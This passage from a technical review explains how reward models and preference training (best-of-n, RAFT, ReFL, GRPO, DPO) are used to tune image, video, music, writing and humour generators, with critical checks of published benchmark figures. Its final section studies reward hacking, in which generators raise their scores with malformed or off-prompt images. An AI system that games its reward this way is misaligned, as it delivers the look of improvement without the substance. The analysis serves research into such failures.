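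This filter removes many careless answers, but it also removes pairs on which people's tastes differ. Strict filtering may not improve accuracy, either. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence answers in their text comparisons were less useful than confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out.

HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL, a model with about 7 billion parameters that processes pictures and text. HPSv3 gives each picture a mean score and a spread, as distributional preference learning does.

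| Model | Accuracy on ImageReward's test | Accuracy on HPSv3's test |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 58.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.9% |

Most of the improvement on the new test seems to come from the larger network. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on the new data, it reached 63.5%, slightly below HPSv2, an earlier model trained on older data. A 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%. Predicting a spread instead of a single score added just 0.6 points to the full model.

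On ImageReward's test, however, HPSv3 is less than 2 points better than ImageReward itself, despite training on about nine times as many comparisons. A likely reason is that each answer in that test is one person's ranking, while HPSv3's own data came from many raters and was filtered for agreement. The difference between HPSv3's 66.8% on ImageReward's test and 76.9% on its own may therefore reflect differences between the tests more than how well HPSv3 judges images.

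### A test with the mistakes taken out

In many of these comparisons, the losing output has an obvious flaw. Raters found deformed bodies in about a fifth of the pictures collected for ImageReward. A reward model could score well by detecting flaws such as extra fingers, without learning anything about beauty.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to separate the two abilities with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 text pairs (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese). They aimed to keep pairs in which both texts were correct and similar in length, so that only creativity, style and emotional effect would decide the winner.

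Two creative-writing teachers outlined tasks in 51 categories, including poems, ghost-written speeches and product reviews. An AI model expanded the outlines into full prompts, which the teachers checked. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt.

The researchers then gave 11 annotators eight hours of training, including practice on 50 examples with agreed answers. The annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least 1, and the lengths were not very different.

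The researchers tested two kinds of reward model. A scalar reward model takes one text at a time and outputs a number, as ImageReward does for pictures. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning about two texts and then picks the better one.

| Reward model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
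| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The scalar models averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. Fourteen general-purpose models, used as judges with no special training for the task, averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues concluded that current methods mainly teach reward models to detect errors, and that judging subjective quality may require a model to reason first.

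### Checking the numbers

According to the paper's abstract, generative reward models achieve 81.8%, but only one of the three did, and only in English. The other two scored between 50% and 63%, much like the scalar models, and the three averaged about 65% across both languages. In English, the scalar RM-Mistral-7B matched the 14-billion-parameter generative model. At least one scalar model had learned something relevant, since a score of 62.6% on 1,200 pairs is far too high to be luck.

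The scalar average may contain a mistake as well. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, down to the decimal, and the same average. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copying error. AceMath is also an odd choice for this test, because its developers built it to judge mathematics.

The claim that models fail badly in particular genres rests partly on tiny samples. AceMath scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, which the paper calls a 43-point swing. But almost all the poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, which implies about 11 pairs, and the role-playing scores are consistent with 13. If so, AceMath got 2 out of 11 right in poetry and 8 out of 13 in role-playing. Coin tosses would get 2 or fewer out of 11 about 3% of the time, and with more than a hundred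 genre scores in the table, a score this low could occur by chance.

The texts also differed in length. The winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, although the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790. A model that scored texts higher just for being longer might therefore have had an advantage.

The benchmark may not have removed every error. The losing Chinese texts averaged 1.1, and the annotators' guide described texts that score 1 as formulaic or flawed, with faults such as awkward wording, so some of them could have lost because they were clumsy.

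The benchmark also reveals little about disagreements in taste. Requiring two out of three annotators to agree on which text is better excludes very little, because two always will unless there are ties. The required gap in scores matters more, because it removes close contests. The annotators had also learned a shared definition of creativity, which may differ from what the public enjoys reading. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed, so readers can't tell how far 81.8% is from the best possible score.

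### Can a single score capture taste?

Even with better numbers, the experiment couldn't show that scalar models learn to detect errors instead of taste. Ying and colleagues compare the low scores with the 95% that reward models reach on a benchmark of safety, facts and following instructions, which uses completely different prompts. A fairer test would use the same story pairs twice, with and without errors in the losing text. A simpler explanation for the low scores could be that these models had seen few judgements of creative writing in training.

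In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for that explanation. They collected stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts and readers vote on it. They paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with clearly more votes as the winner. They required the winner to be the more recent story, since older stories have had longer to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories didn't win more often.

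After training on 43,827 such pairs, the best scalar model predicted the winner in 78% of new pairs. A generative model that named the winner without explaining its choice did about equally well. Training a generative model to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI judge not trained on these pairs, reached 73%. These results suggest that a single score can capture a good deal of readers' taste without written reasoning.

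The researchers also read 50 of the pairs to see why stories won. Winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while losers tended to be dry or confusing. Some losing stories had grammatical errors, but the errors generally didn't explain the loss, so a model that only caught errors would probably have scored well below 78%.

The votes came from one forum, so some of the 78% may reflect that community's habits rather than the quality of the stories. As a partial check, Fein and colleagues had the scalar model rank new stories written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then asked 46 people to compare the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. Their preferences generally agreed with the model's rankings.

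Even so, reward models probably learn errors more easily than matters of taste. Nearly everyone dislikes a deformed hand, so pairs that contain one push the scores in the same direction. When raters split 60–40 over a style, the pairs push in both directions and mostly cancel out. A model trained on pooled ratings will therefore learn large score gaps for errors and small ones for contested matters of taste. A model that reasons before choosing would have the same problem if it learned from the same pooled choices, because the problem comes from the training data and the loss.

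Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Chen and colleagues built the creative-writing part of LongJudgeBench from 263 WritingPreferenceBench pairs. With no written criteria, GPT-5.2 was right 52.7% of the time, and the best judge, Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on, was right 63.9% of the time. The order of the texts caused part of the trouble. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on 62% of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order, and each of those pairs counted as half correct. To reach its overall score of 58.4%, it must have been right on about 72% of the pairs where it was consistent. It may therefore be better at judging writing than its score suggests, though its judgements were unreliable.

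Trained reward models do somewhat better. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six public ones, which scored 57% to 70% on LitBench and 53% to 59% on another writing benchmark. They then tried to improve generative reward models with human critiques. A generative model that reasons badly still has an even chance of naming the right winner, and ordinary training rewards it when it does. The researchers therefore trained a second model on 12,000 human critiques to list the points a good critique should cover, and gave the reward model extra reward for covering them. With one base model, this raised accuracy from 66.7% to 69.6% on LitBench and from 61.9% to 65.2% on the other benchmark, compared with rewarding correct choices alone. The small gain suggests that people's reasons contain some information that their choices don't.

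A more accurate reward model is not always more useful for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges to name the better story immediately and others to reason first, then used both kinds to train story-writing models. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs of human-written stories at every size tested. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story-writing models trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak score. The two kinds of judge had learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference, and the scores came from another AI model, fitted to Reddit votes, rather than directly from people. Still, accuracy on a fixed set of human-written stories was a poor guide to how well the judges would compare new stories from a model that kept changing during training.

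## Changing the generator to earn better ratings

Developers can use a reward model just to sort a generator's outputs, or they can use it to change the generator itself. To compare the methods, suppose the film studio's generator makes vivid images 30% of the time and muted ones 70%. The reward model scores vivid images 1 point higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means 73% of raters prefer the vivid image when they see one of each.

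### Choosing the best of n

The simplest method is best-of-n, the rejection sampling that Lee and colleagues tried. The studio generates n images for each prompt and shows the user only the one with the highest score. No parameters change, but users see a very different mix of images. They get a muted one only if all n are muted, so the share of vivid images is

1 − 0.7ⁿ.

This comes to 51% for two images, 76% for four and 96% for nine.

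Xu, Liu and colleagues tested ImageReward this way on sets of 9, 25 and 64 images. Annotators preferred its choices to random ones 77% of the time and to CLIP's choices 69% of the time.

Best-of-n needs no training, but the studio has to pay for n images whenever a user wants one. It is also unlikely to find images that the generator almost never makes. If one face in a thousand is truly uncanny, fewer than 1% of batches of nine will include one. A larger batch helps, but it also gives the reward model more chances to pick an image it has scored too highly.

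### Fine-tuning on the best outputs

The studio can instead fine-tune the generator on its own highest-scoring images, using the ordinary denoising objective. This changes the generator's parameters, so the studio generates the training images and fine-tunes once, and afterwards needs only one image per request.

A method called RAFT repeats this process, and the effect compounds. Suppose the studio keeps the best of every four images, and the generator learns to reproduce that selection exactly. The share of its images that are vivid rises from 30% to 76% after one round, and to 99.7% after two.

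Other methods also use the low-scoring images. Reward weighting, which Lee and colleagues used, trains on all the images but gives more weight to those with higher scores. Dataset filtering adds real pictures and labels the bad generated ones as weird, so the generator can learn to tell them apart.

Xu, Liu and colleagues tried these methods on Stable Diffusion with ImageReward as the scorer, along with a method of their own called ReFL. People then ranked the images that each version made for 466 prompts from real users:

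| Method | Win rate against the original generator |
|---|---|
| Reward weighting | 39.5% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% |
| ReFL | 58.8% |

RAFT got worse with every round, which Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the generator's own flawed images. Reward weighting did badly, and they think this was because even poor images kept some weight. Both methods had worked in their inventors' experiments, and the researchers suggest that real users' prompts were harder. However, they were comparing their own method with other people's, and may have tuned their own more carefully.

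### Passing the reward model's gradient into the generator

Filtering uses only the score of a finished image. But a reward model is a network, so an algorithm can also calculate how a small change to the image would change the score. It can then trace this back to the generator's parameters and calculate how to adjust each one to raise the score. These adjustments make up the gradient. ReFL uses it as follows:

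1. The generator begins removing noise as usual. The full process has 40 steps.
2. At a randomly chosen point in the last ten steps, the algorithm stops and has the generator predict the finished image directly.
3. The reward model scores this prediction, and the algorithm passes the gradient back through that one step to update the generator.
4. The algorithm also trains the generator on real captioned pictures, which keeps it from changing too much.

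The researchers chose the last ten steps because ImageReward's scores were uniformly low for predictions from the first 15 steps, and generally distinguished good images from bad ones only after about 30 steps. Training was very unstable when they used only the final step.

ReFL gives the generator more detailed guidance than a score alone, but it works only if the algorithm can calculate a gradient from the score back to the generator's parameters. The algorithm can't calculate a gradient through a person's vote, or directly through a language model's choice of a word. ReFL also needs a lot of memory, which *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a particular problem for video. The gradient also points towards any change that raises the score, even one that people would dislike.

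### Reward minus a penalty for changing

Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) usually start from the same objective. The developer wants high rewards, but also wants the generator to stay close to the original, which already makes realistic images. So training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new ‖ old).

The second term, the KL penalty, is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The divergence is the average of log(new probability/old probability) over the new generator's outputs. The developer chooses β, and a larger β penalizes the same change more heavily.

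With β = 1 in the example, a generator that doesn't change has an expected reward of 0.30 (counting a vivid image as 1 and a muted one as 0) and a penalty of zero. If it makes only vivid images, the reward rises to 1 but the penalty is 1.20, so the total falls to −0.20. The total is highest, at 0.42, when 54% of the images are vivid, which gives a reward of 0.54 and a penalty of 0.12.

A formula gives this best choice directly:

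new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β)/Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call these ideal probabilities p*. Solving the formula for the reward and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β × KL(new ‖ p*).

The first part doesn't depend on the new generator. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so the objective is highest when the new generator matches p*.

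For vivid images with β = 1, the formula gives 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82, compared with 0.7 for muted ones, and 0.82/(0.82 + 0.7) ≈ 54%. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Share of vivid images |
|---|---|
| No training | 30% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% |

With β = 0.25, the generator makes vivid images 96% of the time, although 27% of raters prefer muted ones. This would happen even with a perfectly accurate reward model, because the objective rewards the highest average score. At a β of about 0.54, the share of vivid images would match the 73% of raters who prefer them, but nothing in the method leads developers to choose that value.

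The KL penalty also preserves only what the original generator already produced. Muted images remain at β = 1 partly because the original generator made so many of them. If it had made them only 5% of the time, their share would have fallen to about 2%.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers can't use the formula directly, because Z is a sum over every output the generator could make. Reinforcement learning moves the generator toward the solution by trial and error, making high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely while applying the KL penalty. It needs only the scores, so the reward can be as simple as pass or fail.

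Many current systems use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers first developed for language models. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of outputs, and the algorithm compares each output's score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average)/(group standard deviation)

If four faces score 5, 4, 4 and 3, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO makes the first face more likely and the last one less likely, and limits how much a single update can change their probabilities. An older method, PPO, normally trains another network to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory.

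Dividing by the standard deviation causes a problem for subjective qualities. Scores of 4.01, 4.00, 4.00 and 3.99 produce the same advantages as 5, 4, 4 and 3. If four faces are about equally frightening, the algorithm still pushes the generator towards one and away from another, perhaps because of noise in the reward model.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the generator has to make new outputs throughout training. The developer also has to run the reward model and, for the KL penalty, a copy of the original generator. The advantage is that the scores apply to the generator's current outputs rather than to images from an older version. The main danger is reward hacking, in which the score rises while the outputs get no better or even get worse.

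### Direct preference optimisation

DPO fine-tunes the generator directly on human comparisons, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) first proposed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which begins with the formula for the ideal probabilities, old probability × exp(reward/β)/Z:

1. Solve the formula for the reward:
 reward = β log(new probability/old probability) + β log Z.
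2. Take two outputs for the same prompt, one that a rater preferred and one that the rater rejected. Z is the same for both, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:
 reward gap = β log(new/old for preferred) − β log(new/old for rejected).
3. Put this gap into the loss that developers use for reward models:
 loss = −log σ(reward gap).

The loss contains only the probabilities that the new and old generators give to the two outputs. Developers can calculate these for a language model, so they can train it directly on pairs.

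For example, suppose β = 1 and fine-tuning has doubled the probability of the preferred output and halved that of the rejected one. The reward gap is log 2 − log ½ ≈ 1.39, which implies an 80% chance that a rater would choose the preferred output. With β = 0.1, the same change would imply only a 53% chance, so training would keep pushing the two probabilities apart.

DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute because the generator doesn't have to produce any outputs during training. In the original experiments, on language models, it did as well as existing methods or better with almost no tuning. But Xue and colleagues report that it consistently does worse than reinforcement learning.

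One weakness is that the loss depends only on how likely the preferred output is relative to the rejected one. It can fall even if the preferred output becomes less likely, as long as the rejected output's probability drops more. The probability removed from both goes to other outputs, which no rater has judged.

DPO's solution also depends on how developers combine votes. If the training pairs keep the 73–27 split between vivid and muted images, the solution is the same as before: 54% vivid with β = 1 and 96% with β = 0.25. If the studio instead replaces the votes on each pair with a majority verdict, and vivid always wins, the loss keeps falling as vivid images become more likely relative to muted ones. The best solution is then to make no muted images, whatever the value of β. In practice, developers stop training before the generator reaches that point.

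Training on pairs can also give a generator preferences that nobody intended. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored images with a model that answers 61 yes-or-no questions about qualities such as composition, lighting and detail. They found that a public set of human comparisons favoured some qualities more than others, and that an image generator trained on it with DPO did too. They therefore trained only on pairs in which one image was at least as good as the other on every main dimension. This should prevent one quality from improving at another's expense, but it leaves out the pairs that show how much people care about one quality relative to another, such as a scarier face and a better-lit one.

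### Images that form over many steps

A language model assigns a probability to each token it chooses, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. Reinforcement learning and DPO both need such probabilities. But a diffusion model builds an image over many denoising steps, and calculating the probability of the finished image is usually impractical.

In 2023, Kevin Black and colleagues proposed DDPO, which gets around this by treating each denoising step as a separate choice. The model predicts a slightly cleaner image and adds a little random noise, so the result of each step follows a bell curve and its probability is easy to calculate. The reward model scores the finished image, and the algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the steps that led to it. But a single score can't show which step made a face frightening. According to Xue and colleagues, methods of this kind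 also became unstable with more than about 100 prompts.

Most newer image generators are flow models, which pose another problem for reinforcement learning. The starting noise determines the finished image, so the steps involve no randomness. Reinforcement learning needs randomness to try alternatives and compare them.

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) solved this by adding random noise at each step and adjusting the step to compensate, so that the images at every stage have the same overall distribution as before. They could then apply GRPO. Too little noise slowed learning because the generator explored too few alternatives, and too much ruined the images. Generating rougher training images, with 10 denoising steps instead of 40, made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The finished generator still used all 40 steps.

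The clearest gains were on automated objectives. Training raised a Stable Diffusion model's accuracy at drawing the right objects, colours and positions from 63% to 95%. With the KL penalty, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 4.01. Without it, the model reached the same accuracy, but the quality score fell to 2.77.

The researchers also trained the model on PickScore, a reward model fitted to people's choices between images. This time, removing the KL penalty didn't harm image quality, and the average PickScore was slightly higher without it (23.41 versus 23.31). But the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. Much the same happens to muted images in the example when β is very small. The KL penalty prevented this loss of variety, but training took longer.

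Xue and colleagues independently applied GRPO to images and video, and left out the KL penalty because it made little difference to performance. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Xue and colleagues measured performance with reward models and tests of how well images matched their prompts, which wouldn't detect a loss of variety.

They also compared several methods on an older Stable Diffusion model, using a later version of the Human Preference Score both as the reward and as the test:

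| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.239 |
| DPO | 0.241 |
| DDPO | 0.297 |
| ReFL | 0.357 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 |

These figures measure how well each method raises a given score, not how much people like the images. Training on this reward alone tended to make images look unnatural and "oily". It also lowered another generator's accuracy on prompts about objects and positions from 66% to 56%. Adding CLIP as a second reward made the images look more natural and raised that accuracy to 69%. In a separate test on several hundred prompts, human artists consistently preferred the fine-tuned image and video generators to the originals.

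Training a video generator takes more hardware than training an image generator. Xue and colleagues used 8 high-end graphics processors to train the image generator Stable Diffusion and 64 to train a text-to-video generator.

### DPO for images and video

Diffusion-DPO, also from 2023, adapts DPO to diffusion models by replacing the probability of an image with how well the model removes noise from it. Developers add noise to the preferred and rejected images, then measure how much the new generator's error has fallen on each, compared with the original generator's. The loss is

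−log σ(β/2 × (improvement on preferred − improvement on rejected)).

Training therefore makes the generator better at reconstructing images that people preferred and worse at reconstructing those they rejected.

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), many of the researchers behind Flow-GRPO adapted this loss to flow models. They collected 182,000 comparisons of videos from 12 generators. Professional annotators compared each pair on visual quality, motion and how closely the videos matched the prompt, with ties allowed. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgements, used it to relabel the training pairs, and fine-tuned their own video generator on the new labels.

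The mathematics of diffusion models suggested a β that almost vanishes when the video is mostly noise. This version scored well on visual quality and motion but often ignored the prompt. Keeping β constant worked much better. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored each version above the original generator:

| Method | Visual quality | Motion | Match to prompt |
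|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred videos | 61% | 76% | 46% |
| Reward weighting | 59% | 70% | 48% |
| DPO, varying β | 88% | 91% | 28% |
| DPO, constant β | 91% | 81% | 68% |

These percentages probably overstate the improvement, because the same reward model had labelled the training pairs. In a separate test, human judges also preferred the version with constant β to the original. But training for too long made the videos significantly worse, even as some scores improved.

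They also tried using the reward model's gradient to adjust each video as it formed, without changing any parameters. This let users choose how to weight the three qualities. Giving half the weight to visual quality and half to motion raised both, but only 27% of the videos scored above the original for matching the prompt. Other researchers have steered a sketch-drawing model in a similar way, by adjusting the internal numbers it turns into a sketch.

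*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that since mid-2025, researchers have extended methods like Flow-GRPO to speech enhancement, 3D objects and robot control. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes newer variants that train the generator on its own outputs, weighted by their rewards, without calculating probabilities.

### Music

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) used human feedback to further train MusicLM, a Google model that turns a written description into music. MusicLM predicts a sequence of sound tokens, much as a language model predicts words, so the researchers could use standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

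The researchers first put MusicLM on a public website. Each prompt produced two 20-second clips, and users could award a trophy to the one they preferred. The website gave no instructions about what to listen for. After excluding users who hadn't played both clips, the researchers had 300,000 comparisons.

A reward model trained on these comparisons predicted the winner of new pairs 60% of the time. The researchers agreed with the users equally often when they judged 156 pairs themselves, so the model's low accuracy is probably due in large part to differences in taste.

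The researchers trained three versions of the generator. MusicRL-R learned from two rewards, an automated score for how well the music matched the description and a model's prediction of raters' scores for sound quality. MusicRL-U learned from the users' preferences. MusicRL-RU started from MusicRL-R and then learned from the users' preferences.

Experienced listeners compared clips for 101 prompts, with three listeners judging each pair. Excluding ties, they preferred MusicRL-R to the original in 83% of comparisons, MusicRL-U in 74% and MusicRL-RU in 87%. Training with a reward model that was right only 60% of the time still improved the music.

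The users' preferences weren't necessary for a large improvement, since MusicRL-R did at least as well without them. Comparing MusicRL-RU with MusicRL-R better measures what they added, and listeners preferred MusicRL-RU 66% of the time.

Cideron and colleagues then examined what had influenced the users' ratings. Removing the written description from the reward model's input hardly affected its accuracy. Users preferred the clip that matched the description better only 51.6% of the time, and the clip with better predicted sound quality 53.3% of the time. But when the reward model received only three to five seconds of audio, its accuracy fell from 60% to 56%. A few seconds are enough to hear whether a recording is clean, so users were probably also responding to how the music developed.

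Training MusicRL-U on users' preferences raised its predicted sound quality from 3.5 to 4 out of 5. The listeners may therefore have preferred it partly for its cleaner sound rather than for better music. The listeners were also hired for their experience, so the test didn't show whether ordinary users liked the results.

Training on the users' reward also became counterproductive sooner, in fewer than 2,000 steps, compared with about 10,000 for the other two rewards. The researchers chose when to stop partly by listening to the music.

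*Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a review of later work, still describes the MusicRL comparisons as the largest known collection of human preferences for generated music. The comparisons are private, so other researchers can't train on them.

### Humour

Every week, The New Yorker publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to suggest one. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) used more than 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from eight years of these contests. The rating website showed promising captions to more voters, so the best ones received the most ratings.

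The researchers applied best-of-n, fine-tuning on good captions, reinforcement learning and DPO to the same language model, and measured how funny and how varied the captions were. They concluded that current methods such as reinforcement learning and DPO had clear limitations on creative tasks. However, GPT models judged which captions were funnier, so this part of the study is weak evidence about what makes people laugh.

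In a different comparison, people judged captions by Claude 3 Opus, then one of the strongest models available, against human captions from the contest's top ten. The human captions did better, but they had a big advantage because each contest attracts more than 6,000 entries. Taking the top ten is a form of best-of-n with a very large n and people as the scorers.

Later work made more progress on judging captions than on writing them. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) tested whether a model could tell which of two captions the crowd had ranked higher. Better descriptions of the cartoons, explanations of the jokes and fine-tuning on the crowd's preferences raised accuracy from 67% to 82.4%, about the same as that of leading human experts. Asking the model to imitate particular groups of people made little difference.

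*On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) uses preference training (DPO) to improve a model that scores captions rather than the separate system that writes them. *HumorGen* (2026) trains the generator, but on a fixed set of varied jokes, because generating new ones during training can be unstable and take a lot of compute when the goal is as subjective as comedy.

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, left the generators unchanged and relied on selection. They entered a contest in which systems wrote jokes about a news headline or with required words, and people voted on pairs of jokes. Their system worked like this:

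1. Three commercial language models wrote a total of 50 jokes for each task. They first listed associations with the topic, then combined them into jokes.
2. The system removed jokes that broke the rules, and all but one of any group that were nearly the same.
3. A language model compared the remaining jokes in pairs on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline.
4. A simple formula, fitted to people's choices between other jokes, used these features to predict which joke in each pair people would prefer. The system ranked the jokes by these predictions and submitted the winner.

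Removing duplicates matters because language models repeat themselves, and choosing the best of 50 jokes helps little if nearly all 50 are the same. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite an earlier study in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were versions of the same 25.

The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. Selection may not fully explain these results, since the system also used strong models and a careful method of writing jokes, and the contest didn't test each part separately.

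Tikhonov and Ivanov also tested whether a model of one audience's taste works for another. A version fitted to votes on Reddit jokes predicted the winner of new Reddit pairs 83% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 52% on jokes judged by hired raters and 51% on jokes from the researchers' own voting website, both about the same as guessing. A generator fine-tuned on the Reddit votes could therefore become much funnier to Reddit users but no funnier to the other two groups.

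## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard on ratings

Some of the generators described above got worse when their developers trained them for too long. The music model got worse within 2,000 steps of training on users' preferences, and a video generator made worse videos while some of its scores were still rising. Failures like these have three causes.

Suppose the film studio trains its generator on its fear score for weeks, and the faces get worse. The reward model may have predicted the ratings wrongly, giving high scores to faces with melted ears that frighten nobody. Or it may have predicted them correctly, but the raters clicked within two seconds on faces that startled them and would find those faces silly in the finished film. Or the ratings may reflect what the raters really find frightening, but the generator keeps making the same good face.

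A more accurate reward model would help with the melted ears, but it would reward the easy shocks just as strongly and wouldn't stop the repetition.

### Reward models that mispredict people

Hard training can turn a reward model's rare mistake into a common one. Suppose one picture in 1,000 from the original generator has a certain deformity, and the reward model wrongly scores those pictures 2 points above all the others. With the KL penalty described earlier, the ideal share of deformed pictures depends on the strength of the penalty, β:

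| β | Share of deformed pictures |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% |

This reward model could score very well on an ordinary accuracy test, because very few of the test pictures have the deformity. The mistake leads to reward hacking only when training makes such pictures common.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this happens with different rewards. They trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator from DeepSeek, in runs of about 3,000 steps. One run used the second version of the Human Preference Score, another used an object detector, a third used a model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt, and a fourth combined the preference score with the detector.

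Training on each reward mainly raised that reward's score and closely related ones. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching model lowered the scores for beauty and human preference. Training on the preference score raised the beauty score, but the pictures matched their prompts less well, and soon after 1,200 steps the measurements began to collapse. PickScore, another model fitted to people's choices, didn't rise consistently under any of the rewards. The two preference models therefore gave conflicting results on whether preference training had helped, so at least one of them mispredicted human taste.

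Preference training also produced pictures with vivid, over-saturated colours and unrealistic scenes. Rewards from the detector and the prompt-matching model led to plain compositions with the requested object in the middle, probably because such objects are easy to detect. Malformed objects appeared under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

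To find out why the rewards allowed this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had such malformations, which the researchers call artefacts. They then checked which picture each reward model scored higher, counting a tie as half right:

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Malformed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
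| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| Human Preference Score | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, 53% is no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor did worse than guessing, so training on it might encourage malformed objects. The detector usually gave both pictures the same score, because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket.

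ArtifactReward is the researchers' own addition. They ask an existing model that processes pictures and text whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is the probability that it answers "no". They improved the wording of the question using about 200 labelled pictures, without retraining the model. They used a language model to generate new wordings based on the mistakes made with earlier ones, and kept whichever worked best. The final question mentions irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. The 80% figure may be somewhat too high if the test pairs overlapped with the pictures used to tune the question.

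Adding ArtifactReward to the other rewards made the pictures more realistic. The table gives GPT-4o's scores for the larger version of Janus-Pro, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Preference score | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Preference score and detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
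| Preference score and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

ArtifactReward lowered the beauty score, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. AI judges gave these scores, so a comparison by human raters would be stronger evidence. The damage also depended on the model being trained. A smaller version of Janus-Pro scored much lower before training, and training it on each reward raised all three of its scores from GPT-4o, even though its pictures contained malformed objects.

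Other kinds of reward hacking leave no visible defect. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a reward model from about 800,000 human comparisons and used it to train a version of Stable Diffusion. They also tracked PickScore, which they didn't train on. Both scores rose at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell. By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts hadn't mentioned any, and drifting towards an animated style when the prompt didn't ask for realism.

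A well-drawn person in a landscape meant to be empty is not an artefact, so ArtifactReward would probably not detect it. The raters may well have liked pictures of people, but they never said that every picture should include a person.

### How far the usual safeguards help

Liu, Yang and colleagues found that KL penalties, limits on the size of each update, and continued training on real pictures all delayed hacking. But a KL penalty holds back real improvements as well as mistakes. In the example with the deformity, any β that keeps deformed pictures rare would also suppress an equally rare kind of picture that deserved the extra 2 points.

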